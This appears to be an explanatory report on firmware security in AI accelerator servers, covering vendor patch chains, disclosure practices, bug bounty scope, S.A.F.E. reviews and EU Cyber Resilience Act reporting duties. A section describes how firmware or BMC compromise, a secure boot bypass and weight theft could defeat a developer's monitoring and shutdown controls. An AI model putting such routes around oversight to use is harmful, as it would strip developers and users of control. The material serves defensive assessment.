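# Security of AI hardware and firmware in the supply chain: disclosure, patching and who is responsible

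## The firmware in an AI server and the companies behind it

Companies train and run large AI models on servers filled with AI accelerators, which are chips built for that work, such as NVIDIA's GPUs (graphics processing units) or Google's TPUs. Every such server also contains firmware, which is software stored on a device to start and control its hardware, below the operating system. Chip vendors, server makers and their suppliers write nearly all of this firmware, sign it so that the hardware can reject code from anyone else, and fix its flaws. The AI developer depends on all of these companies but often doesn't know who they are.

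Because of that dependence, somebody has to assess the suppliers, agree with them on who does what, check the machines on arrival, report flaws, install patches, and decide what to do about flaws that will never be patched. These tasks all start with knowing what is inside the server and whose code it runs.

### Inside an eight-GPU server

NVIDIA's DGX B200 is a good example because NVIDIA publishes a list of the parts whose firmware an owner can update. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide* describes the machine's two trays. The motherboard tray holds the host processors (the ordinary CPUs that run the operating system) and a management controller. The GPU tray holds the eight GPUs, the NVSwitch chips that connect them, and a second management controller. The July 2026 list, in NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1*, has 25 lines. Some lines are alternatives,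 since different servers have different brands of drive. Even the power supplies have firmware. The list names eight companies besides NVIDIA that make parts: Broadcom, Astera Labs, Intel, Samsung, Micron, Kioxia, Delta and LiteOn.

The GPU is at the bottom and contains several small processors of its own. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes three of them in the H100, an earlier NVIDIA model. The Foundation Security Processor starts early and checks NVIDIA's signature on the code for the GPU System Processor (GSP), which then sets up the GPU and manages its resources. The third, SEC2, handles security tasks. NVIDIA signs the code for these processors and keeps most of it closed, so customers cannot audit most of it, and the researchers had to infer what each processor does by intercepting its exchanges with NVIDIA's software. They could not determine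 which processor handles attestation (signed evidence of what firmware a device is running), because an NVIDIA talk assigns it to the Foundation Security Processor and NVIDIA's patents assign it to SEC2. They argue, reasonably, that this makes no difference to security, since both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip.

Firmware reaches the GPU by two routes. Some of it is stored on the GPU board, and NVIDIA ships it in the package for the GPU tray. The GSP's firmware is a set of files inside the driver package, according to NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware*. The driver is the operating-system software through which programs use the GPU, and an NVIDIA note in Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* describes it as two portions, one on the host processor and one on the GSP. Anyone who updates the driver therefore updates firmware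 too. If a cloud provider gives a whole GPU to a tenant (a customer who shares the provider's hardware with others) and the tenant runs its own operating system, the tenant updates the driver and the GSP's firmware, and the provider updates the rest of the firmware.

The GPU's memory sits in the same package as the processor. It has no separate entry in the update list, so any software mitigation for a weakness in the memory has to come through NVIDIA's firmware or driver. The host processors contain updatable code, called microcode, that controls how they carry out some instructions. Intel and AMD write and sign the microcode for their own chips, and it usually arrives inside the start-up firmware or with an operating-system update.

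Start-up firmware starts the host processors and then hands control to the operating system. Many people still call it the BIOS, though its modern form is UEFI. Most of the industry bases its firmware on EDK II, open-source code that the TianoCore project maintains. Dan Goodin of Ars Technica writes that the firmware companies AMI, Insyde and Phoenix all use EDK II extensively, in a report reproduced in Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026). These companies sell their versions to server makers, who adapt and sign a build for each model.

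The management controller, or BMC, is a small separate computer on the server's board that lets operators control the server remotely, even when the server is off. It has its own firmware, operating system and network address (TechSpot, *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws*, 2026). Server makers commonly build its software on AMI's commercial product, MegaRAC, or on the open-source OpenBMC. *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC, including a way to bypass its login, which shows that open-source firmware is not necessarily secure.

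The server also contains network cards, switches that move data inside it, and small chips called retimers that clean up signals on the way. Each has firmware from its own maker. Larger systems have more pieces of firmware. According to NVIDIA's manual for the rack-sized GB200, the company ships separate firmware files for the BMC, the GPU-side controller, two families of network device and the switches, and the switch tray has its own BMC and start-up firmware.

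The top layer is the software that shares GPUs among tenants. The cloud provider's hypervisor, the program that divides one server into virtual machines, can assign a whole GPU to one customer. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides a single GPU into parts that are supposed to stay isolated, but Gu and colleagues cite earlier research that found problems with the isolation.

For someone who owns a DGX B200 or a similar server, the duties fall roughly like this:

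| Layer | Who writes the code | Who signs it | Who ships the update | Who installs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU and its internal controllers | NVIDIA | NVIDIA | NVIDIA, in the GPU tray package and the driver | Server owner; for the driver's share, whoever runs the operating system |
| GPU memory | No separate update | – | – | – |
| Host processor microcode | Intel or AMD | Intel or AMD | Server maker or operating-system supplier | Server owner |
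| Start-up firmware | TianoCore, then a firmware company, then the server maker | Server maker | Server maker | Server owner |
| Management controllers | AMI or the OpenBMC project, then the server maker | Server maker | Server maker | Server owner |
| Network cards, switches, drives | Maker of the part | Usually the maker of the part | Server maker or maker of the part | Server owner |
| Driver | NVIDIA | NVIDIA or the operating-system supplier | NVIDIA or the operating-system supplier | Whoever runs the operating system |
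| GPU-sharing software | NVIDIA and the hypervisor's developer | The same companies | The same companies | Cloud provider |

NVIDIA is both the chip vendor and the server maker for a DGX, which shortens the supply chain. Many buyers get the same GPUs in another company's server. Dell's *PowerEdge* support article shows that Dell puts the firmware for NVIDIA's H100 board into a Dell update package, which owners install through Dell's management controller. Cisco has its own upgrade script for its GPU server. Customers of different server makers can therefore receive the same NVIDIA code on different days.

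### The words for a flaw and its repair

A *vulnerability* is a flaw that someone can use to make a system do what its owner did not permit. *AI found 18-year-old EDK II flaw that can bypass Secure Boot* (Reyes, 2026) traces a recently found vulnerability in EDK II to a wrong length calculation added to the network-boot code in April 2008.

The flaw's *CVE*, the public identifier for a known vulnerability, is CVE-2026-97631. Its *CVSS* score, a standard severity rating from 0 to 10, is 9.5. The score describes the flaw in general, not its effect on a particular server. An attacker has to reach the machine during the short period when it is loading its operating system over the network, and must also know its firmware build to run code on it.

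A *security advisory* is a vendor's notice of a vulnerability, the products affected and the fix. NVIDIA calls its advisories security bulletins. A vendor's *product security team*, or PSIRT, receives reports of vulnerabilities and organizes the fixes. Gu and colleagues sent their findings about the H100 to NVIDIA's PSIRT.

*Coordinated disclosure* means telling the vendor about a flaw first and publishing it after an agreed time for repair. The *embargo* is the period in which those who know about the flaw keep it secret. Google and Anthropic, whose AI models had independently found the EDK II flaw, had arranged an embargo until January 2027. AMI published the details and a fix in September 2026, according to Goodin's report, and TianoCore published its advisory on October 22.

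A *patch* is an update that removes the flaw, such as HPE's corrected start-up firmware, with builds dated November 11 to 13. A *mitigation* is a setting or practice that makes the flaw harder to exploit without removing it, such as turning off network boot on servers that do not need it.

### One component from AMI to the AI developer

A patch for AMI's MegaRAC management software passes through several companies, because AMI is an upstream supplier whose product other companies build into theirs. Its BMC software is in millions of devices, and SecurityWeek lists Dell, HPE, Lenovo, ASUS and NVIDIA among the makers. In March 2025 Eclypsium, which sells firmware security products, disclosed a flaw that let an attacker bypass the software's login remotely.

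AMI released its fix on March 11, The Hacker News (2025) reported. Server owners could not install it until their server's maker had worked it into its own version of the firmware, tested it and released it. HPE published its bulletin for the Cray XD670, an eight-GPU machine for AI work, on March 20, according to TechRadar's *Asus patches security flaw which could have bricked servers*. Lenovo's patch appears to have come on April 17, 37 days after AMI's. ASUS's patches are harder to date because the dates on its firmware files do not show when customers could get them. Network World, quoted by itwbennett in *Vendors Slowly Patch Critical MegaRAC Flaw*, found that patches for four ASUS motherboards had appeared only that week in April, although the files were dated March 12 to 28.

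The patch then reaches the cloud provider or data-center operator, who has to take machines out of service to install it, and this can take a long time. On June 25, 106 days after AMI released its fix, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be using. It gave federal agencies a deadline of July 16, according to the record at NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. CISA evidently thought there were still machines to patch.

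The AI developer that rents those machines comes last. It normally has no access to the BMC, so it cannot install the patch or check for it directly. What it learns depends on what the provider chooses or has agreed to tell it.

A chip vendor may depend on other companies to fix a flaw, or the flaw may be in its own chip. In 2020, NVIDIA's DGX servers used a BMC board from Quanta that ran AMI's software, and a researcher told Threatpost that NVIDIA "had to push several vendors to get a fix" (*NVIDIA Patches Critical Bug in High-Performance Servers*). In another case, AMD found weaknesses in the small management controller on its MI300X accelerator, and the server maker Supermicro then issued its own notice to customers, *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-6016, February 2025*.

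Some companies in the supply chain are slow even to respond to a reported flaw. CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates vulnerability reports among vendors, notified the server maker GIGABYTE of a flaw in AMI's start-up firmware on April 8, 2026, and GIGABYTE's statement confirming it is dated July 8. At the top of a chain, there may be nobody in charge of the code. According to Reyes, the part of EDK II that contained the 2008 error has had no designated maintainer since mid-2023.

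### What a flaw at this level can do to an AI system

Theft of model weights is the harm most specific to AI. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere, free of the developer's restrictions and monitoring. A GPU needs the weights in readable form to compute with them, so they are unencrypted in its memory while the model runs. NVIDIA's confidential computing feature, which is meant to keep data secret even from the machine's operator, encrypts traffic between the host processor and the GPU. It does not protect against a flaw in the GPU's controllers, because those controllers hold the encryption keys.

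An attacker who can write to memory might prefer to change a model's weights instead of copying them. The model would keep running, but its answers would be worse, or wrong in cases the attacker chose. Smith and Ingram (2025) argue in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that attackers who target AI systems are moving toward aims like these, such as lowering accuracy or causing a flood of false alarms. They discuss motives and opportunities, but don't count how often this has happened through firmware. The AMD flaws come fairly close technically, since Supermicro's notice lists data corruption as a possible effect. But the corrupted data might not include weights, and the notice describes only what could happen.

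Eclypsium's *A Historic First* lists what an attacker could do with control of a BMC, including forcing endless reboots that the owner cannot stop and changing voltages to destroy hardware. It warns of an "existential threat to the enterprise" where training takes weeks and costs millions of dollars, though Eclypsium has a commercial interest in that warning. Developers save copies of a model as it trains, so they usually lose only the work since the last copy when a server reboots. Physical damage across a large cluster, or an attacker who also reached the saved copies, would be much worse.

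Control of the machine that every software safeguard runs on is the broadest of these harms, and it can lead to all the others. A developer's output filters, activity logs, access limits and shutdown tools are programs, and they run on an operating system that the firmware started. In Google's lab test of the EDK II flaw, engineers started an unsigned operating system on a machine with secure boot, which is supposed to run only validly signed code, switched on. An attacker who can do that controls the operating system beneath the safeguards. Control can also spread from one controller to another. According to the UAE Cyber Security Council (2025), NVIDIA fixed a flaw, with a CVSS score of 8.1, that let an administrator of the BMC on the motherboard become administrator of the separate controller on the GPU tray. Mondoo lists a similar flaw, with a score of 6.7, in the newer B300, GB200 and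 GB300. A developer that claims its model is contained or monitored is assuming that the firmware is sound, and it should be able to say why it believes that.

### Why security software in the operating system misses most of this

Antivirus programs and similar tools examine files, memory and processes that the operating system can see, which excludes most of the code in this section. The BMC and the controllers inside the GPU run on their own processors with their own memory. Start-up firmware runs on the host processor, but it runs first, so malicious code there can alter the operating system before any security tool loads.

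Security software can query a device for its firmware version. NVIDIA's standard command-line tool, for instance, displays the version of the GSP firmware. The number is correct on an intact GPU, but it comes from the driver and the device being checked, so altered firmware could return any number. Attestation is designed to replace that number with evidence that is hard to forge.

Eclypsium also calls network monitoring "blind", which seems too strong. A BMC has a network address that outsiders can find. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports that researchers at the security company runZero located about 86,000 BMCs exposed to the open internet. An operator who watches the management network from outside the server can notice a BMC contacting machines it shouldn't, but cannot tell that way whether its firmware is genuine.

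### Accidents, tampering and counterfeits

People use "supply-chain risk" for three problems that need different remedies. Most of the cases above are accidental flaws, where an engineer's mistake spread with the product and a patch removes it.

Tampering means deliberately altering firmware or hardware at the factory, in transit or during use, and a patch may not undo it. In 2019 researchers at Eclypsium demonstrated that an attacker could put malicious BMC firmware on a rented cloud server and that it would still be there when the next customer took over the machine. Between customers, a provider therefore has to restore firmware it knows to be good as well as wipe the drives.

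Accidental flaws and deliberate tampering can be hard to tell apart from the code alone. The most serious flaw NVIDIA fixed in its DGX servers in 2020 was a set of login credentials written into AMI's firmware. Either a careless engineer or a malicious one could have written the same lines. The owner needs the same patch in both cases, but if the act was deliberate, the supplier also has to find out who did it and what else they changed.

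A counterfeit is a part that is not what the seller says it is: a copy, or a used or cheaper chip with a new label. The motive is usually fraud, and the part may contain no malicious code and work for years. But the vendor's updates may not install, and the vendor may refuse to support it. Careful buying is the main defense, and modern GPUs make counterfeits easier to detect. Each H100 has a unique identity key built into the silicon during manufacture, which a copy would lack. A cheaper GPU sold under a false label would have its own genuine key, so the buyer has to check both that the key is real and that it belongs to the right model.

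## Judging a chip vendor's security record before buying

Only the company that signs a chip's firmware can patch it. Anyone who buys AI accelerators is therefore also choosing who will patch them for years, and switching vendors is expensive once the machines are running.

The buyer should start with a list of exact products, because a vendor may treat its product lines very differently. AMD, for example, pays outsiders for flaws in its recent server processors, but its AI accelerators are not on the list of eligible products. For each product, the buyer can then work through seven steps:

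1. Read the vendor's disclosure policy and find out when customers hear about a flaw.
2. Ask how long the vendor took, from report to fix, for serious firmware flaws in the past two years.
3. Open several recent advisories and CVE records, and check whether a program could work out from them which versions are safe.
4. Check whether the vendor's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, covers this product's firmware.
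5. List the attacks that the vendor excludes, and compare them with where the machines will stand.
6. Find out how much of the firmware's source code is public.
7. Look for an independent review of the firmware version on offer.

### When customers learn of a flaw, and how long the fix takes

In its *PSIRT Policies*, NVIDIA promises to notify customers, in most cases, once it has a practical workaround or an update. This is defensible because earlier notice could help attackers, but a customer may unknowingly run a vulnerable machine until then. In *Ongoing Product Assurance*, Intel says its product security team tries to reproduce each reported flaw, closes the case if it can't, and otherwise sees it through to public disclosure. Intel also aims to share information about reported flaws with customers, competitors and other vendors. A large buyer should ask whether it would be one of those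 customers and how early it would be told.

The time a vendor takes to fix a flaw is probably the most useful number in the comparison, but it is hard to get. In April 2026, AMD's bounty page showed that the company took less than two weeks on average to answer a report and more than three weeks to decide on it. Those figures don't include the time taken to fix the flaw.

CVE numbers are a rough substitute for actual dates, because each includes a year, usually the one in which the number was reserved. SecurityWeek described an AMD advisory on 14 vulnerabilities in Athlon and Ryzen processors with numbers ranging from 2021 to 2025. Some of those flaws may have gone unpublished for years. But the numbers can mislead, because vendors may reserve them before they have flaws to assign them to, and may fix one product long before another. Arghire's *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* reports that, for a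 2026 flaw in its Linux GPU driver, AMD released fixes for its Instinct accelerators and several other lines in July but planned those for two lines of embedded processors for October. A buyer should therefore ask for the actual dates for each product, and offer to sign a confidentiality agreement if the vendor objects.

### Advisories that a program can read

The owner of ten thousand GPUs can't check advisories against an inventory by hand. Since October 1, 2025, NVIDIA has published some of its bulletins in CSAF, a standard format for machine-readable advisories, and it plans to cover more products. NVIDIA's *Vulnerability Response* also describes VEX documents for its enterprise containers, which are packaged programs. These documents identify which flaws reported by a scanner are false alarms or impossible to exploit in that container.

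CVE records are the other source for automated tools, and NVIDIA writes the records for its own products. In about late October 2026, GCVE's *CVE-2025-23276* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, showed a grade of C for NVIDIA's records, or 65 points out of 100, based on 326 records from the previous 180 days. The grade appears to come from RogoLabs' *CNA Scorecard*, an automated system that measures how completely each issuer of CVE numbers fills in its records. It does not measure how secure the chips are or how fast NVIDIA repairs them. Some of the missing points may reflect an industry-wide habit, because the security company Socket found that issuers commonly score zero for identifying the affected software in a standard form.

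The record for CVE-2025-23276, a flaw in NVIDIA's Windows installer, shows how incomplete data makes more work for the owner. It includes a severity score and a weakness type, but it lists the affected versions only as "R535, R570, R575", which are whole driver branches, and doesn't give the first safe version. A scanner that relied on this record would flag every driver in those branches, patched or not, and someone would have to check NVIDIA's bulletin to tell which were safe.

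A misleading entry in a vulnerability record can be worse than an empty field. CIRCL's *CVE-2024-21950* (2026) reproduces AMD's record for a flaw in the remote management firmware of its MI300X and MI300A accelerators. AMD entered "No fix planned" in the field for unaffected versions. A person can see what AMD meant, but software might treat the accelerators as safe when they will stay vulnerable. A completeness score would not necessarily reveal this problem, so a buyer should read a handful of the product's records as well as looking up the grade.

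### What bounties cover and what vendors exclude

AMD's bug bounty program pays up to $30,000 for a hardware flaw, $15,000 for a firmware flaw and $10,000 for a software flaw. The eligible products include two recent generations of EPYC server processors but not the Instinct accelerators that AI developers buy, so a researcher who finds a flaw in an Instinct accelerator should expect no reward. The program also excludes attacks that require opening the machine's case and flaws that originate in other companies' components.

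NVIDIA's bug bounty is newer. Intigriti, a company that runs such programs, announced it in July 2025 in *Intigriti teams with NVIDIA to launch bug bounty and vulnerability disclosure program* (Barlow, 2025). Rewards range from $150 to $15,000, according to the directory entry *NVIDIA Public Bug Bounty*. The bounty's 11 targets are all software, such as the CUDA libraries that programs use to access the GPU, and none is GPU firmware. NVIDIA also has a separate disclosure program that pays nothing.

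The scope of a vendor's bug bounty is good evidence of where it wants outsiders to look for flaws. Neither of the two main sellers of AI accelerators currently offers bounties for flaws in the accelerator's firmware. Money is not researchers' only motive, though, and many report flaws to NVIDIA anyway.

The programs also restrict what researchers may publish. NVIDIA and Intel forbid participants from discussing a flaw without prior written consent. AMD applies the same rule even to reports it judges ineligible or out of scope, so a researcher could report an accelerator flaw, receive nothing, and still need AMD's permission to warn anyone. A lack of public flaw reports is therefore weak evidence that a product is secure.

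Vendors also exclude some attacks from the *threat model*, the set of attacks that a product is supposed to withstand. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* responds to academics who found a possible way to run their own code on the company's security processor. The attack needs physical access, which AMD says is outside the threat model of SEV-SNP, its confidential computing feature for virtual machines. AMD released mitigations anyway, starting on December 2, 2025. Customers may therefore get mitigations for an excluded attack, but they have little basis for demanding a fix. This may be acceptable to a company that keeps its servers in its own guarded building, but it is a much bigger problem for a developer that relies on confidential computing to protect its model weights in somebody else's data center.

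### Why the number of CVEs misleads

A vendor with many published flaws may write bad code, search harder for flaws than its rivals, or publish more of what it finds. Buyers can't tell which from the number of flaws alone, although vendors use that number as if buyers could.

In its annual security report, Intel (2026) counted 85 flaws published from 2023 to 2025 in the firmware of AMD's root of trust, the hardware component on which all later firmware checks depend. It counted 12 in the firmware of its own root of trust. But AMD's staff found 72 of the 85, and 2023 was the first full year in which AMD published flaws it had found internally. A vendor that kept such flaws to itself would have a lower count. AMD's security processor also does more jobs than Intel's, as Intel acknowledges, so it has more code that could contain flaws.

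Counting only the flaws that outsiders found is fairer, and AMD still looks worse. Outsiders found 13 flaws in AMD's root-of-trust firmware and none in Intel's, and 19 in AMD's confidential computing firmware and 5 in Intel's. This is evidence in Intel's favor, but Intel chose the categories, and nobody knows how hard outsiders looked for flaws in each company's firmware.

It can be unclear whether a vendor or an outsider found a flaw. According to the copy of AMD's notice in MiTAC Computing's *Security Center*, AMD discovered a group of processor flaws while investigating a report from Microsoft about related attacks, so one could credit either company.

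Intel's hardware vulnerability counts are a good test of the "diligent searching" explanation. The company fixed 374 vulnerabilities in 2024, of which 21 were in hardware, and its staff found all 21, as SecurityWeek's *Intel Patched 374 Vulnerabilities in 2024* (2025) reported. In 2023 it fixed about 10 in hardware. In Intel's *Proactive Security Assurance*, Anders Fogh, who leads the company's offensive security research, attributes the increase to investment in formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check that a design has a required property, and to checking chips already on sale for flaws that engineers had found in chips under development. Those checks produced a significant share of the 21.

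The explanation is plausible, and it means both readings of the number are partly true. Intel searched well, but it had also sold chips with flaws that it found only later. However, Intel has interpreted both falls and rises in its flaw counts to its advantage. SiliconANGLE's *Intel report highlights continued security assurance investments growing bug bounty program* (2024) lists a 39% fall in hardware and firmware flaws among Intel's achievements for 2023, while Intel attributed a 208% rise in software flaws to the growth of its bounty program and other work with researchers. The count can't reflect badly on any vendor if a fall is taken to show better products and a rise to show better searching.

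"All found internally" may also be true because few outsiders were in a position to look. Outsiders don't have the design files, and 84% of the bounties Intel paid for 2024 were for software. The statement supports the view that Intel has a capable internal team, but it is weak evidence about how many flaws remain.

Buyers should be even more careful with Intel's claim that 96% of the flaws it fixed in 2024 came from its own "proactive" efforts. Tom's Hardware's *Intel roasts AMD and Nvidia in its latest product security report* (2025) took this to mean that Intel had found them internally. But Intel's report from the previous year (Intel, 2024) counted the bounties it pays to outsiders as proactive efforts. Intel also disclosed that 53% of the 2024 flaws had earned a bounty. If the definition stayed the same, Intel's staff found roughly 43% of them. The Tom's Hardware article also initially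 reported 78 AMD vulnerabilities with no planned fix, then corrected this to six vulnerabilities affecting 78 products.

A buyer can't calculate the internal share for NVIDIA, because its acknowledgments page doesn't fully account for who found what. On that page, NVIDIA mostly credits outsiders, with occasional large entries for its own offensive security team, including 14 CVEs in 2025. CVE records have a field for this information, but NVIDIA entered "unknown" in the installer record described above. If vendors filled in that field consistently, buyers could avoid most of this guesswork.

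### Why vendors keep testing in-house

Security academics have complained in interviews that chip companies rarely engage the leading labs to test their products. University researchers do find flaws, and NVIDIA's acknowledgments name people at Tsinghua University, Yonsei University and VU Amsterdam, among others. The credits don't show whether NVIDIA invited any of them, paid them or gave them access to source code. Labs that test a design before it goes on sale can report flaws while the vendor can still change the silicon, which researchers who buy the chip at retail cannot do.

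Vendors have reasons to keep security testing in-house. Fogh argues that putting researchers into Intel's development process lets them and the engineers learn from each other faster, and that product teams now find more flaws themselves as a result. Source code is also a trade secret. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops shared designs for data-center hardware, lists "competitive objections" to sharing code among the obstacles to independent testing. These are good reasons to choose outside testers carefully and bind them to secrecy, but weaker reasons to have none, because an internal team may share the designers' assumptions about what an attacker would try.

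The stakes are higher when people want to rely on a chip's security features for more than ordinary data protection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines whether states could use such features to check each other's compliance with AI rules. The study, which drew on 18 expert interviews overall, concludes that cheats could probably get around such checks until there is substantial progress on open problems, one of which is developing "highly vetted" designs for secure boot and confidential computing.

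### What an independent firmware review covers

Microsoft and Google set up the best-known review scheme, the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.), with the Open Compute Project in 2023. Cloud providers had been commissioning their own audits of the same devices and keeping the results to themselves. Under S.A.F.E., a vendor has its firmware reviewed once, and every customer can use the result.

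The reviewer sees far more than a customer would. According to the Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023), the reviewer reads the source code of both the updatable firmware and the ROM, the start-up code fixed in the chip. They look for ways around secure boot, leftover debugging functions, outdated libraries and passwords written into the code. Passwords in the code were the mistake in the AMI firmware on NVIDIA's 2020 servers. Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, who carry out such reviews, add in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (2025) that the vendor supplies internal design documents, circuit diagrams and access to its experts.

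Reviews have three levels, each building on the one before. Scope 1 covers the code and architecture of a component. Scope 2 adds the boundaries between components that trust each other to different degrees. Scope 3 adds physical attacks, such as disturbing a chip's power supply so that the chip skips a check. IOActive (2026), another reviewer, recommends Scope 3 for parts such as the root of trust and the stores of long-term secrets. A buyer worried about physical access should look for a Scope 3 review.

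The vendor gets a detailed confidential report, fixes what it can, and has the reviewer test the fixes. The public gets a short signed report with the scope of the review, each remaining vulnerability with its CVSS score, and a hash of the firmware, which is a fingerprint that changes if the firmware changes. A buyer can use the hash to check whether the reviewed version is the one on offer. This matters because NVIDIA, AMD and other vendors release new firmware often, and a newer version may contain a flaw that the reviewed one didn't.

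S.A.F.E. has some serious limits. The review has no pass or fail result, so a product with known flaws can carry the endorsement. The vendor chooses the reviewer and decides whether to publish anything. It can also leave out findings that need a long time to fix, typically for up to 90 days, or hold back the whole report. *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* (Bryankel, 2023), which introduced the scheme for Microsoft, calls the public reports "unredacted" and describes verifying that firmware is free from vulnerabilities, which no code review can establish. However, the reviewer may refuse to issue the short report if the vendor withheld information it needed.

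The framework also doesn't specify what a secure device must have. The Open Compute Project addressed this in January 2026 with S.O.L.I.D., a set of requirements for particular kinds of device, as Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* explains. Buyers can now ask a vendor which requirements its product meets and have a S.A.F.E. reviewer check the answer.

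Some AI hardware has been through at least part of the process. In 2023, AMD was among the first companies to prototype a short public report, which covered its MI300X accelerator. NCC Group reviewed Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that chip makers can build into their products. AMI had its start-up firmware and MegaRAC management software reviewed in 2024, but only the Community Editions, so a buyer whose server runs a different edition can't rely on those reviews.

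NVIDIA's H100 has had another kind of outside check. Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* reports that it was validated at Level 2 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptography. Corsec helped NVIDIA obtain the validation. FIPS 140-3 validation tests a product's cryptography against a fixed list of requirements. Validation is useful for a buyer who needs the certificate, but it doesn't replace a search for mistakes in the rest of the firmware.

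Publishing the source code would let anyone conduct such a search. Intel has published the code for the module that runs TDX, its confidential computing feature for virtual machines. NVIDIA's GPU firmware is mostly closed. Even the Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*, which explains how part of that firmware checks the rest at start-up, relies on public drivers and documents and is current only up to the Ampere generation, which preceded the H100.

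### Putting the vendors side by side

The table is current as of late 2026. "Not checked" means the buyer still has to look up the answer, which the vendor may well publish.

| Criterion | NVIDIA | AMD | Intel | Arm | Google and Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure policy | Usually notifies customers once a workaround or fix exists | Has a disclosure program; bounty participants need consent to publish | Discloses flaws it can reproduce; shares reports with other vendors | Not checked | Not checked |
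| Time from report to fix | Not checked | Bounty page gives response times only | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Advisories and records | Some bulletins in CSAF; CVE records graded C | Publishes bulletins; at least one misleading CVE record | Publishes advisories; format not checked | Publishes advisories; format not checked | Not checked |
| Bug bounty | $150–$15,000; no GPU firmware listed | $500–$30,000; Instinct accelerators not listed | Yes; amounts and scope not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
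| Outside audits | FIPS 140-3 for H100; S.A.F.E. not checked | S.A.F.E. prototype for MI300X; third-party audits of EPYC | Assessments with cloud providers | Not checked | Not checked |
| Openness of firmware | Mostly closed | Not checked | TDX module source is public | Not checked | Not checked |
| Declared out of scope | Not checked | Physical attacks on SEV-SNP; opened cases in the bounty | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

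The advisory behind Arm's entry covers nine flaws in Mali GPUs, which are not data-center accelerators. Arm designs processors that other companies build into their chips, so someone buying a server with Arm-based processors also has to ask the chip's manufacturer about its security record.

A published ranking of vendors is a poor substitute for finding the missing information. Intel's 2026 report cites a study by ABI Research that scored Intel at 82.2, Qualcomm at 68.5, AMD at 65, NVIDIA at 61.7 and Arm at 45.3 for security practices. Intel calls the study independent, but it appears to be the one that SiliconANGLE described in 2024 as commissioned by Intel. The study also rates whole companies, while a buyer choosing between two accelerators needs to know about those products.

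Buyers should give the most weight to the vendor's answers on repair times and independent review, because they will depend on that work. Bounty sizes and record grades can help them choose between otherwise closely matched vendors. If a vendor won't give repair dates even under a confidentiality agreement, the buyer should plan for long delays and ask for a deadline in the contract.

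## What the law requires of chip suppliers and AI developers

Since September 2026, EU law has required the makers of connected hardware and software to report flaws that attackers are using. From December 2027 it will also require free security updates. Before these rules, disclosure was mainly voluntary (Werry, Kerr-Shaw et al., *Get Ready*, 2026).

The new law applies to suppliers. Other EU laws set security duties for AI developers and determine when someone harmed by a faulty product can claim compensation. One of the largest gaps between these laws affects AI developers that rent their servers.

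### Who counts as a manufacturer

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software that can connect, even indirectly, to a device or network. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) list motherboards, integrated circuits and separately sold firmware as examples. A GPU, the server that contains it and the software on the BMC can therefore each be a product with its own manufacturer.

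The manufacturer is the company that markets the product under its own name, even if another company designed or built it. NVIDIA is the manufacturer of a DGX. When Dell sells a server with NVIDIA's GPUs inside, Dell is the manufacturer of the server, and NVIDIA is the manufacturer of the GPUs it sells separately. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, under guidance the Commission published in July 2026, anyone who assembles components into a new product and sells it under their own name is the manufacturer of the whole product. The guidance isn't binding, as Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes, but it shows how the Commission interprets the law.

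An importer is a company in the EU that brings in a product under a foreign company's name. It must check that the manufacturer has assessed the product and prepared the required documents, and it must tell the manufacturer about any flaw it learns of. Distributors have fewer checks to make. An importer or distributor takes on all the manufacturer's duties if it sells the product under its own name or makes a "substantial modification", meaning a change that affects the product's compliance or its intended purpose. A reseller that refurbishes GPU servers and loads its own management firmware could become a manufacturer this way. A cloud provider that makes the same changes to servers it keeps probably would not, because it doesn't put the modified machines on the market.

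Renting out computing power, such as GPUs, does not count as selling a product under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA). The Act covers a cloud service only if a product's manufacturer is responsible for the service's design and the product needs the service to perform one of its functions. A server maker's online console for managing its machines might qualify. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE had argued for a similar boundary in *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing solutions under the CRA* (2025). Medium-sized and large cloud providers come under a different EU law, the NIS2 directive, which requires them to manage security risks and report significant incidents.

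The duties to report and patch probably don't apply to accelerators that a company designs and keeps in its own data centers. If Google only rents out time on its TPUs, for example, it probably hasn't placed those chips on the market. The duties would apply to a TPU that Google sold to a customer in the EU.

### Reporting flaws that attackers are using

The reporting duty began on September 11, 2026, as the Commission confirmed that day in *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product has three deadlines:

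- Within 24 hours of becoming aware, it sends an early warning that names, where applicable, the EU countries where it knows the product is available.
- Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it describes the product, the general nature of the flaw and the attack, and anything users can do to protect themselves.
- Within 14 days after a patch or mitigation becomes available, it sends a final report on the flaw's severity and impact, the fix, and the attacker if known.

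The last deadline, 14 days, starts only once a patch or mitigation is available, so it never starts for a silicon flaw that has neither, although the authorities can ask for interim reports. The manufacturer must also report severe incidents, such as an intrusion that could put malicious code into its firmware. For these, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due a month after the 72-hour report.

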